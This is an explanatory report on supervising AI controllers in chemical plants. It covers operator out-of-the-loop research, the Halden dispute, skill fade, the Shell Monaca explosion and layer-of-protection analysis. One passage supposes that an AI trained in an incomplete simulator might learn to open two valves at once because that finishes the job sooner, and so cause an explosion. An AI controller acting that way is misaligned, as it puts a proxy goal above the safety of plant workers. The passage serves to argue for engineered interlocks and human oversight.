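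Tests suggest that displays of this kind help with simple automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, the screens showed what controllers, interlocks and other automatic functions were doing at individual pieces of equipment, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation took over the steps of the operating procedures and had its own displays, but the benefit did not appear.

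An AI that adjusts two valves, as at Yokkaichi, resembles the automation in the first two experiments, so a display of its moves and limits has a good chance of helping. An agent that diagnoses an upset and works through a response is closer to the automation in the third experiment, and it is also the kind whose next actions the operator most needs to know.

One influential scheme for designing displays for such agents starts with the agent's goals, then adds its reasoning, and then the outcome it expects. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of this scheme, all on military tasks. Performance and trust sometimes improved, but situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and where it is heading, improved only slightly or not at all. The designs also differed so much that the results are hard to combine. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues did find, in *Adaptable Automation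 Transparency*, that people used automation more accurately when they could see more of how it worked, though letting them choose how much to see brought no further gain.

Ecological displays show the physics of the plant instead of the automation's reasoning. A conventional screen shows a drawing of pipes and vessels with numbers beside them. Designers of an ecological display work out the physical relationships that must hold in the process, such as the balances of mass and energy, and draw them so that a violation is easy to see. For the leaking tank, the display might show inflow and outflow as two bars that should be the same length.

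*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared three types of display in a full simulator of a boiling-water reactor. Six licensed crews used a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and ecological displays. Procedures covered the faults in only half of the scenarios. In each scenario, the crews monitored the plant for five to ten minutes until the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the fault. A process expert scored how closely the operators' actions matched the best solution.

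The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. That is when a controller is most likely to be masking a fault. After the alarm, the type of display made little difference, although in theory ecological displays should also help people solve the problem. With six crews, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. On this evidence, an ecological display could help an operator discover a hidden leak sooner but might not help with the repair.

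Jamieson and Skraaning worked on both sets of nuclear experiments, so the results need repeating by other teams and in chemical plants. None of the crews supervised a learned controller.

### Explaining the AI to the operator

Research on AI explanations in control rooms has only begun to fill that gap. In power grids, AI decision support is still "in its infancy", according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. GridOptions, one of the first tools in use, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and the operators choose one and carry it out. But when an AI runs in autonomous mode, operators receive an explanation as it acts or afterwards.

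*Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes closer to a chemical control room, using a simulated formaldehyde plant and four groups of 23 people. Each group had a different level of support, from unfiltered alarms to an AI decision support system. The sample is large for the field, but most participants were master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25. The AI also advised participants instead of running the plant, so the study does not test the supervision of an AI controller.

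Explanations written for the people who build AI may be of little use to operators. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, concludes this about standard methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose an AI controller raises a column's temperature setpoint by 0.8 degrees more than its average move. SHAP might attribute 0.5 degrees of that to a temperature inside the column, 0.2 to the feed flow and 0.1 to the weather. A data scientist can use those numbers to check the model, but an operator needs to know what the controller is correcting, how far it will move the setpoint and what to do if the correction fails.

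*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that managers of AI-run buildings must be able to understand why the AI acted and to override it, because they are legally responsible for safety. It adds that people will disable a system they don't trust. This is a reasonable design requirement, but the paper does not test it on operators.

Even a clear explanation is limited to the data the controller received. If the temperature sensor inside the column has failed, SHAP may still correctly identify the sensor's reading as the main reason for the move without showing that the reading is wrong.

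## Do operators lose track of a process they only watch?

A display that reveals a fault is useful only if the operator looks at it and knows the process well enough to act. In laboratory experiments, people who leave a task to automation often miss the automation's failures, or recover from them more slowly than people who have been doing the task by hand. Psychologists call such people "out of the loop", meaning they have lost track of the process because automation is running it. Experiments in nuclear simulators have mostly not found this effect, and researchers disagree about whether those experiments were a fair test. The evidence on both sides comes from hours or days of work, while an AI controller may run a unit for months.

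### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is mainly about process plants, and its argument applies almost unchanged to AI controllers. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. But the designer also makes mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble later, and the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. On a distillation column, the AI controller might correct everyday drift and leave the operator to deal with a failed sensor during a thunderstorm.

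The tasks left to the operator need more skill than the routine ones, but the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner after taking over. If the temperature then overshoots, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last move was badly judged. Correcting the overshoot adds to the workload when the process is probably already behaving abnormally.

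The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. People who run a plant by hand remember the latest readings, what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge notes that operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an alarm sounds 12 minutes before harm would occur, the operator has to act in less time than that preparation takes.

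Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it, so operators cannot rely on close watching to stay up to date. This is another reason she wanted the automatic system to do the checking. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

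Watching is also hard work. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) had students act as reactor operators in a simplified simulator. The students checked instruments, detected changes and carried out responses. Detecting changes was the hardest task in every session and produced the highest workload.

Even an alert operator can't check everything the controller decides. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than a person, and it can process more measurements in less time. The operator can therefore judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If operators are expected to follow each decision, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can understand, even if that is less efficient. For an AI controller,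 this could mean giving up some of the energy savings that justified buying it.

Bainbridge adds that the job becomes very boring but still carries great responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be there at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, since its operators learn so little from their daily work.

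Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, so it can't show how large these effects are. Some of the evidence she cites also favours automation. In a preliminary study from 1979, operators reported less stress and better health when their process was easy to control, whether by hand or by good automatic controls. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea by arguing that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can also increase the problems they are meant to solve.

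### Do people notice when automation fails?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known test. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand. An automated system monitored for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse than the other group at detecting the malfunctions the automation missed, an effect the researchers called complacency.

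*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about a very similar experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. In the group with constant automation, the automation caught 14 of them for half the people and 9 for the other half, but this difference did not significantly affect how well people caught the rest. After 40 minutes, people whose automation varied were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant group. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

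This is worrying for autonomous mode, because a controller that holds a column steady for months gives the operator a very consistent experience. However, people in the 1993 experiments detected failures very efficiently when watching was their only task. The danger came when they were also busy with something else. An operator may therefore manage well with one AI-run unit but miss failures after the company adds three more.

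The experiments don't show how well people detect very rare failures. Even the more reliable automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, which participants had to catch. A controller that fails once a year fails once in 8,760 hours. People might well be worse at detecting such rare failures, as Bainbridge expected, but half-hour sessions are too short to measure this.

### Do people notice when the automation is wrong?

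Some operators look at the right readings and still miss the problem. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) showed this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controls normally kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature in range. When an alarm sounded, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the system stable by hand for the minute the repair took.

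One group of 14 did all this unaided. Three other groups of 14 each had a different aid:

- The first aid named the fault.
- The second also listed what to do.
- The third carried out the whole response once the student had confirmed its diagnosis.

When the aids were right, students who used them diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Users of the most automated aid were the fastest, ordering the correct repair after an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 for users of the other two aids.

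In the main test, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues had warned the students that the aids could be wrong and had told them to check each diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong one. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does, made no significant difference to how many students accepted the error.

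Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. The students who caught it spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it looked at the numbers without really taking them in. A plant that checked its operators' vigilance by recording which screens they opened would have counted these 11 students as careful.

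Their second experiment, with 88 students, examined how this trust develops. One failure of the aid affected people more than a run of successes. That is encouraging for a plant where the AI makes small, visible mistakes, but less so for one where its first mistake is serious.

These aids required a person to confirm the diagnosis, so the findings apply more to advisory mode than to autonomous mode. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment, on essentially the same task, with an aid that acted by itself unless the person vetoed it. Its users coped better when the automation later failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the aid gave them a fixed period to object, which an AI controller that moves valves every minute may not do. Practice also affected the results.

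### How well do people take over?

In one of the first experiments on taking over after a failure, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then made it fail. People took longer to decide without it, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Situation awareness fell most among people whose system chose an option and carried it out once they agreed. Planning a route is very different from running a plant, but the experiment supports Bainbridge's claim that people need to take part in decisions to stay up to date with the process.

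*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory that came much closer to an AI-run process unit. Sixteen laboratory employees ran a simulated plant that heated water, mixed it with an invented chemical and supplied two customers. Seven levels, temperatures and concentrations had to stay in range. After a day of training, each person worked with four degrees of automation on each of four days.

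Each 20-minute run included two changes to customer orders and two pump faults. In some of these faults, the pump gradually lost flow without any direct indication. The table gives the average number of seconds the process was out of range in the minute after each event.

| Who controlled the process | After a customer's change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Person did everything | 8.0 | 5.8 |
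| Program suggested actions and person could confirm them | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Person chose which sections to automate | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Program did everything and person watched | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Full automation handled the changes best but left people least able to deal with the faults. Safety shutdowns after a fault were about twice as common under full automation as under manual control. Bainbridge predicted this pattern, and the task was much like the one an AI controller takes over.

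Lost awareness may not explain all of the difference, though. In automatic mode, the person had to switch the pump to manual before adjusting it, which took time. The researchers also froze the simulator and asked people what had happened in the last three minutes. On a scale of 0 to 6, the average score was 5.81 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation. On a question about which readings were currently out of range, people scored lowest under manual control, although the question was probably harder when more readings were out of range. Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that automation made awareness worse, but these scores give little support for that.

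The 16 participants were also still learning. Their average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Only four had worked as process operators. A trained operator would probably spend less time out of range after each fault, but would face faults far less often than every ten minutes.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they had lower situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

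The analysis measured how consistently an outcome followed the degree of automation. A score of 1 meant that the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no relationship. The scores show the direction of an effect but not its size, so an experiment in which each step delayed recovery by a second could get the same score as one in which each step delayed it by a minute. The 18 experiments are therefore good evidence that the trade-off occurs, but a plant can't use them to estimate how many minutes automation will add to its operators' recovery time.

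### The nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the trade-off applies to real control rooms. They point out that 14 of the 18 experiments tested only students. Of the other four, two used military personnel on tasks that their jobs had not fully prepared them for, and two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. These four experiments showed almost no sign of the trade-off in the combined scores.

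Their main evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Licensed crews used a computer system that guided them through tests of a plant's pressure relief equipment. The system came in four versions, from manual procedures to highly automated ones. During the tests, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found that crews with more automation did not handle the valve worse, contrary to what the lumberjack effect would predict. They also found no effect on workload, and situation awareness rose with the degree of automation.

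A French experiment in 2002 gave partly similar results. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or the response to failures. This evidence is weaker because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system.

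The most relevant study for autonomous mode took place at Halden in 2009. Automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, while operators supported it when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of the process.

During the runs, a process expert pressed one button whenever the crew seemed to lose track of the process and another when it recovered. The researchers also looked for unusually poor awareness or performance, studied video and simulator logs, and interviewed the crews. They narrowed the results to 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, which experts then analysed one by one. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

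This is the best evidence that trained operators can supervise extensive automation and still respond properly. But the search was exploratory, and the experiment also varied displays, staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios. During a start-up, the plant also changes constantly and operators expect trouble, whereas an operator supervising an AI controller on a steady column has much less to follow.

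Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "degree of automation" means much in a real plant. For a 1998 experiment at Halden, two process experts and a nuclear engineer rated the degree of automation in six scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the ratings by counting how often, and for how long, controllers, interlocks and other automatic functions were active. They could get almost any rating, depending on the formula. A column with an AI controller has the same problem, because the AI works alongside ordinary loops, alarms and trips. A more useful question is which jobs the operator no longer does.

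### The dispute over the licensed crews

Some of the researchers behind the 2014 analysis objected to the Halden evidence on licensed crews. Their main complaint, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), is that the procedure system never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and a more automated system that was working properly might well have helped the crew deal with it. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how operators would cope if a pump broke while an AI controller was working, but little about how they would cope if the AI opened the wrong valve.

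Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important various readings were, which partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The improvement in awareness barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

By contrast, the operators' own ratings clearly showed more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Ratings can mislead, but these came from the people who did the work and described the problem under study, so the operators may have noticed a weakness that the test was too easy to expose.

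Only eight crews took part, each trying all four versions, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss that mattered in practice. If seven of the eight had responded more slowly with the highest degree of automation, the result would still have missed the usual 5% threshold on a simple test that counts only how many crews did worse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

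Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finding no difference is still informative, and that they suspect any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. In 2024 they proposed a broader classification of automation failures, which includes cases where the automation works as designed but a sensor or other part of the plant gives it bad information. Including these cases seems right for process plants, where level gauges can stick.

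Mica Endsley, who had worked on the 1995 navigation experiment, joined the exchange that year. She accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic failure but agreed with most of the other objections. She added that a valve stayed open in every scenario, so crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. The researchers asked about awareness only at the end, when crews might already have worked out what had happened. The crews also had no competing tasks. Earlier experiments had found larger losses with continuous control than with the kind of checklist used at Halden.

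Endsley also pointed to a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58% of which involved lost awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of a system, but not how often they do, because nobody compiles a similar list of flights where the crew noticed the problem and landed safely.

One of the 18 experiments gives more direct evidence about professionals. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other, which was more automated, also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the more automated one. Expertise therefore doesn't reliably protect people against wrong answers from automation.

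On balance, the trade-off is real, but it does not hold for every crew and task. The laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how badly a trained operator will do after a fault. The nuclear experiments show that good crews can cope, but mainly when they had something to follow and expected a problem. Watching an AI controller on a quiet unit is closer to the continuous tasks on which people did badly. A plant should assume that some loss will occur until tests with its own operators show otherwise.

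Newer research has not resolved the matter. Johnson (2025) presents the trade-off as a risk for industrial systems based on the 2014 analysis, but does not address the objections from Halden. The 2025 experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant tested only AI advice. Partly automated cars are closer to autonomous mode, because the driver watches while the car steers. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies of these cars found an unhealthy level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

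### How fast does manual skill fade?

Operators who have lost track of the process can catch up by studying the screens for a while, but if they have forgotten how to steady it by hand, they can't recover that skill during an upset. The nuclear experiments provide little evidence about this loss of skill, because the licensed operators arrived with their skills intact and spent only a short time with the automation.

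Very short periods of automation seem harmless. In another part of the 1992 research, participants did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let automation do one of them for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when participants returned to manual control.

The spacecraft experiment showed a weak effect after two hours. All the students worked by hand in a first 40-minute session. The groups with aids then used them for three sessions and returned to manual work in a final one. Their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. But students whose aid had carried out the whole response became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range, while those who had carried out the actions themselves became much better at it.

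The difference between the groups came mostly from this improvement. The students had only about a day's training, so those with the most automated aid mainly missed practice that the others got. This is good evidence of a risk to new operators who learn their job beside an AI controller, but weaker evidence about veterans, who would have to lose a skill they already have.

Which job the automation takes also matters. Endsley and Kaber's experiment on a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), produced a similar pattern. According to Manzey and colleagues, people had trouble returning to manual work particularly when the automation had carried out actions for them. An AI controller also carries out the actions itself. If it only recommended valve settings and operators entered them by hand, they would keep some practice in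 making the adjustments, though not in choosing them.

None of these experiments can give a rate of decline over months or years. The loss of practice is easier to estimate. Before the AI took over at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. A person looking after the column for fourteen 12-hour shifts a month would have made 672 rounds of adjustment. If the AI were then off for 1% of the time, that would fall to about seven. Those seven might come during maintenance or start-up, which are poor practice for steadying the column in a rainstorm.

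Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. She wrote that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors could not be expected to have the same skill. Operators who joined the shift at Yokkaichi after the AI took over may have watched the column for years without balancing it alone through a summer storm. They can still get help from colleagues who did the job before the AI, but those colleagues will eventually retire.

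Operators may also gradually forget how to diagnose faults, although two hours of automation did not harm this knowledge. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they develop it by acting on the process and seeing the result. An operator may remember that too much heat drives butane up the column but forget how long the product takes to recover after a correction.

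A plant can measure this decline by timing its operators on a simulator. It could record how long each operator takes to steady the process after a standard upset, first before an AI controller takes over the unit and then every few months. If the process must be steadied within 9 minutes, a rise in the average time from 6 minutes to 10 would mean that the average operator finishes a minute too late.

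## How does the pattern of risk change?

An AI controller can remove many of the small slips that people make in routine running, such as mistyping a setpoint or forgetting an adjustment at the end of a night shift. But it also brings failures that may be rarer and can affect several units or safeguards at once. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends heavily on how much the operator can still do when the controller fails.

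An AI controller could remove many slips. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 rounds a year. If they got one round in 1,000 wrong (an invented rate), they would make about 35 wrong adjustments to the column a year. Most would do little harm, because the operator could correct them 15 minutes later. But some of the most destructive slips happen during maintenance and start-up, when an AI controller may not be involved.

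### The furnace explosion at Shell Monaca

Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics, by heating ethane in seven furnaces. One of them exploded on 4 June 2025, causing an estimated $95 million in property damage, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026). The accident began when a person opened the wrong valve, and no AI controller was in use.

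The furnaces produce coke, a solid carbon residue that collects in large vertical pipes called coke traps. To clean the trap of Furnace 5, workers closed two motor-operated valves in series between the furnace and a quench tower downstream. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) explains that four other furnaces were still making flammable gas at the time. If both valves opened, gas could flow backward from the tower into Furnace 5, where small pilot flames were burning.

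Bureaucracy Times' blog post *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026) describes how a screen made a slip likely. A process control engineer who had never done the job before had to open the valve nearer the tower. The screen showed three valves, tagged 511, 512 and 513, and the one the engineer wanted was near the bottom. When the engineer entered a special mode of the safety system, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, and the engineer opened the furnace-side valve shown there instead.

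An alarm sounded as the wrong valve began to move. The operators were expecting a valve to open, and the alarm's description differed from the expected one mainly by a digit, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. Then the intended valve opened too. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026) reports that about 641 pounds (290 kg) of gas collected before it ignited. The explosion came six minutes after the engineer's mistaken command. Nobody was hurt, but rescuers had to free a contractor from a lift beside the furnace.

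Shell's own hazard analysis had identified the backflow of gas as a potentially fatal explosion hazard. To prevent it, the company relied on 11 administrative controls, which worked only if people knew the rules and followed them. Frazier (2026), in *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker*, quotes the board's finding that employees "had not been adequately trained" and were unaware of the company's safety protocols for the operation.

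The company that licensed the furnace design to Shell had supplied a local control panel with engineered safeguards against backflow, but Shell had not set it up for this job. According to Bureaucracy Times, Shell's analysts had judged the cost of further engineering controls "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". CSB recommends that Shell install an engineered control against backflow that works in every operating mode, and look for other hazards that Shell guards against with administrative controls alone.

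### Would an AI controller have prevented it?

An AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi would have made no difference at Monaca, because it adjusts valves to keep a running process steady, and the engineer at Monaca was reopening isolation valves after maintenance. The same is true of other recent accidents. Chemical Engineering's *CSB issues final investigation report on 2023 Marathon plant fire* describes a start-up in which an open valve let the process flow bypass a heater. A tube in the heater ruptured, and the fire seriously burned one employee and caused about $350 million in damage. Chemical Processing's *CSB issues new incident reports final findings on Pemex Dow chemical releases* mentions two events in 2025 in which workers opened the wrong equipment during maintenance.

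An AI with a larger role might have carried out the return to service itself. It would have sent its command straight to a valve's tag, so, unlike the engineer, it would not have been misled by a screen that jumped back to the top. But if somebody had entered the wrong tag when setting up the AI, it would have opened the wrong valve at every furnace, every time, where a puzzled person might have hesitated.

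Such an AI could also have caused the explosion if its training simulator left out gas flowing backward from the tower. The AI would then have had no reason to treat two open valves as dangerous, and it might have learned to open both together because that finishes the job sooner.

A fixed rule would have stopped both the person and the AI. After the accident, Shell added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if somebody has mistakenly opened the furnace-side one. The logic needs no learning or judgement, and engineers can test it in an afternoon. For a known hazard, an interlock like this is a much better remedy than a more capable controller. An AI controller is more useful where nobody can write down the rule, as with the two valves at Yokkaichi.

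### How engineers add up the safeguards

Engineers compare such choices with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident scenario at a time, estimate how often its initial cause occurs, and list the protection layers that could stop it. Each layer has a probability of failing when the plant needs it. Multiplying these numbers gives the expected frequency of the accident:

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{cause}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

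Suppose a vessel's pressure control fails once in 10 years. After hearing the alarm, the operator fails to prevent the accident 1 time in 10, and a separate shutdown system fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose a company installs an AI controller, and the operator loses track of the process so completely that their response always fails. If the AI fails as often as the old controls did, the accident frequency rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years. The AI would have to fail only a tenth as often as the old controls to bring the frequency back to the original figure. The table also includes a milder case, where the operator still succeeds half the time.

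| | Control fails | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
| AI no more reliable, operator's response worthless | Once in 10 years | Always | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| AI ten times more reliable, operator's response worthless | Once in 100 years | Always | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
| AI ten times more reliable, operator succeeds half the time | Once in 100 years | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 years |

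All these numbers are illustrative, but 1 in 10 is a common figure for an operator's chance of failure. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* treats this as one "credit" and offers a tool to check whether a particular alarm response qualifies for it. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm of the lower-integrity type, together with the operator's response, reduces risk by a factor of "up to 10". An engineer can assume no more than that for such an alarm, and a poor one may reduce risk much less.

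An AI controller may weaken the factors that earn the operator's response its credit. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists the key influences as the operator's time to respond, training, human factors and the reliability of the alarm system. An operator beside an AI controller may get a later alarm and less practice. An engineer who swaps the controller in the analysis but leaves the operator's 1 in 10 figure unchanged is assuming that the new controller does not make the operator's response less reliable.

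Some companies avoid the problem by giving operators no credit, partly because human error is hard to measure, as *LOPA and Human Factors* notes. Such a company's calculated risk stays at one accident in 1,000 years even if its operators lose touch with the process, but its real risk could rise. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues that people deserve credit because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, which simple trip logic can't do.

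### Upsets that the controller doesn't cause

The break-even figure of ten holds only if every upset starts with a control failure, and many don't. Suppose a cooling pump on the same vessel also fails once in 50 years, which no controller can prevent. Before the AI, the total is (0.1 + 0.02) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00012 accidents a year. With a perfect AI controller and an operator who stops no upsets, the pump alone gives 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the plant's risk is two-thirds higher even without any control failures.

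If the operator goes from stopping nine upsets in ten to stopping none, the AI has to prevent at least 90% of all upsets to compensate. This is probably the best argument for spending money on the operator as well as the algorithm, but it depends on an extreme assumption. In the experiments on supervision, people usually got slower or missed more faults, but they didn't become useless. If the operator's failures only doubled, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the AI would have to prevent half of all upsets, which is far more plausible for a unit that people used to adjust by hand.

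An AI controller's failure rate is also the number engineers know least about. A conventional loop typically fails because a sensor, valve or computer breaks, and the industry has decades of records on those failures. An AI controller can fail while all its equipment is working, for instance by making a series of permitted moves like those that overfilled Alhazmi's simulated stripper.

### Why the safeguards must be independent

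Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong, as it would have been at Monaca. If each of Shell's 11 controls there had failed independently 1 time in 10, all 11 would have failed together once in 100 billion attempts. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell had carried out essentially the same operation successfully 19 times before, so the failure came on about the 20th attempt. A gap in people's knowledge of the rules could defeat many of the controls together, so they were not independent.

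The layers may also be missing when they are needed. Shell's earlier analysis had counted two safeguards against the explosion, an operator's response to a high-methane alarm and a start-up procedure. At one credit each, meaning a tenfold reduction in risk, they would together have cut the risk by a factor of 100. But somebody had suppressed the alarm, and the staff weren't using that procedure.

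On an AI-run unit, a sensor that feeds both the controller and the operator's screen is an obvious shared weakness. If it sticks at a normal value, the AI makes the wrong moves while the operator sees nothing wrong. In the pressure example, suppose such a sensor causes one in ten of the control failures, or one failure in 100 years. The effect on the accident rate depends on which safeguards use it:

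| What uses the faulty sensor | From the sensor (per year) | From other control failures (per year) | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller only | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00009 | 10,000 years |
| Controller and operator's screen | 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 5,300 years |
| Controller, screen and shutdown system | 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.00009 | 99 years |

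The risk nearly doubles when the AI and the operators' screen rely on the same sensor. It becomes about 100 times higher when the shutdown system relies on that sensor too, and improving the AI's policy would not reduce it. At Buncefield, the alarms depended on the gauge that stuck, so they did not sound.

The international standard IEC 61511 covers the last row. As quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, it forbids the shutdown system from sharing a device with the control system if one failure could both create the emergency and disable the response, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. That rule protects the trip but does not by itself give the operator a second sensor to check, so many AI-run units could be left in the middle row.

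Operators were never a perfectly independent layer either. *Integrate people into process safety* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) points out that an operator's response can prevent an incident or, if it is wrong or late, start one. Slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) add that the operator both controls the process and protects it, which makes independence hard to demonstrate. If an operator opens the wrong valve because they have misunderstood the process, the same misunderstanding may lead them to dismiss the alarm.

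When an AI controller makes the adjustments, the operator can assess an upset without being committed to the moves that caused it. This helps only if the operator has information that doesn't come from the AI and still understands the process. If the operator sees only the AI's readings and forecasts, their judgment depends on the AI instead of on their own earlier decisions.

### One error in many units

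People make different mistakes at different times, whereas copies of the same software make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. An AI controller that works well on one column will probably spread to others, along with any flaw it has.

This can change the risk even if the average number of failures stays the same. Imagine a site with 20 similar units, each of which has a serious upset once in 10 years. That is two upsets a year for the site. If they are independent, the chance of two on the same day is tiny, and it should happen only about once in 190 years:

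$$365 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{2} \times \left(\frac{1}{3650}\right)^2 \approx 0.005 \text{ a year}$$

If all 20 units instead have the same AI controller, with a flaw that appears only in a one-in-10-year heatwave, the average is still two upsets a year, but all 20 units have their upsets on the same afternoon. The operators, the steam supply and the flare may be able to handle two units in trouble at once, but not 20. A LOPA of any single unit would not reveal the problem, because each unit's accident frequency looks the same as before.

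In July 2024, a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The case shows how fast a shared error can spread, but it doesn't indicate how likely one is in a chemical plant, because those computers weren't using AI to control distillation columns.

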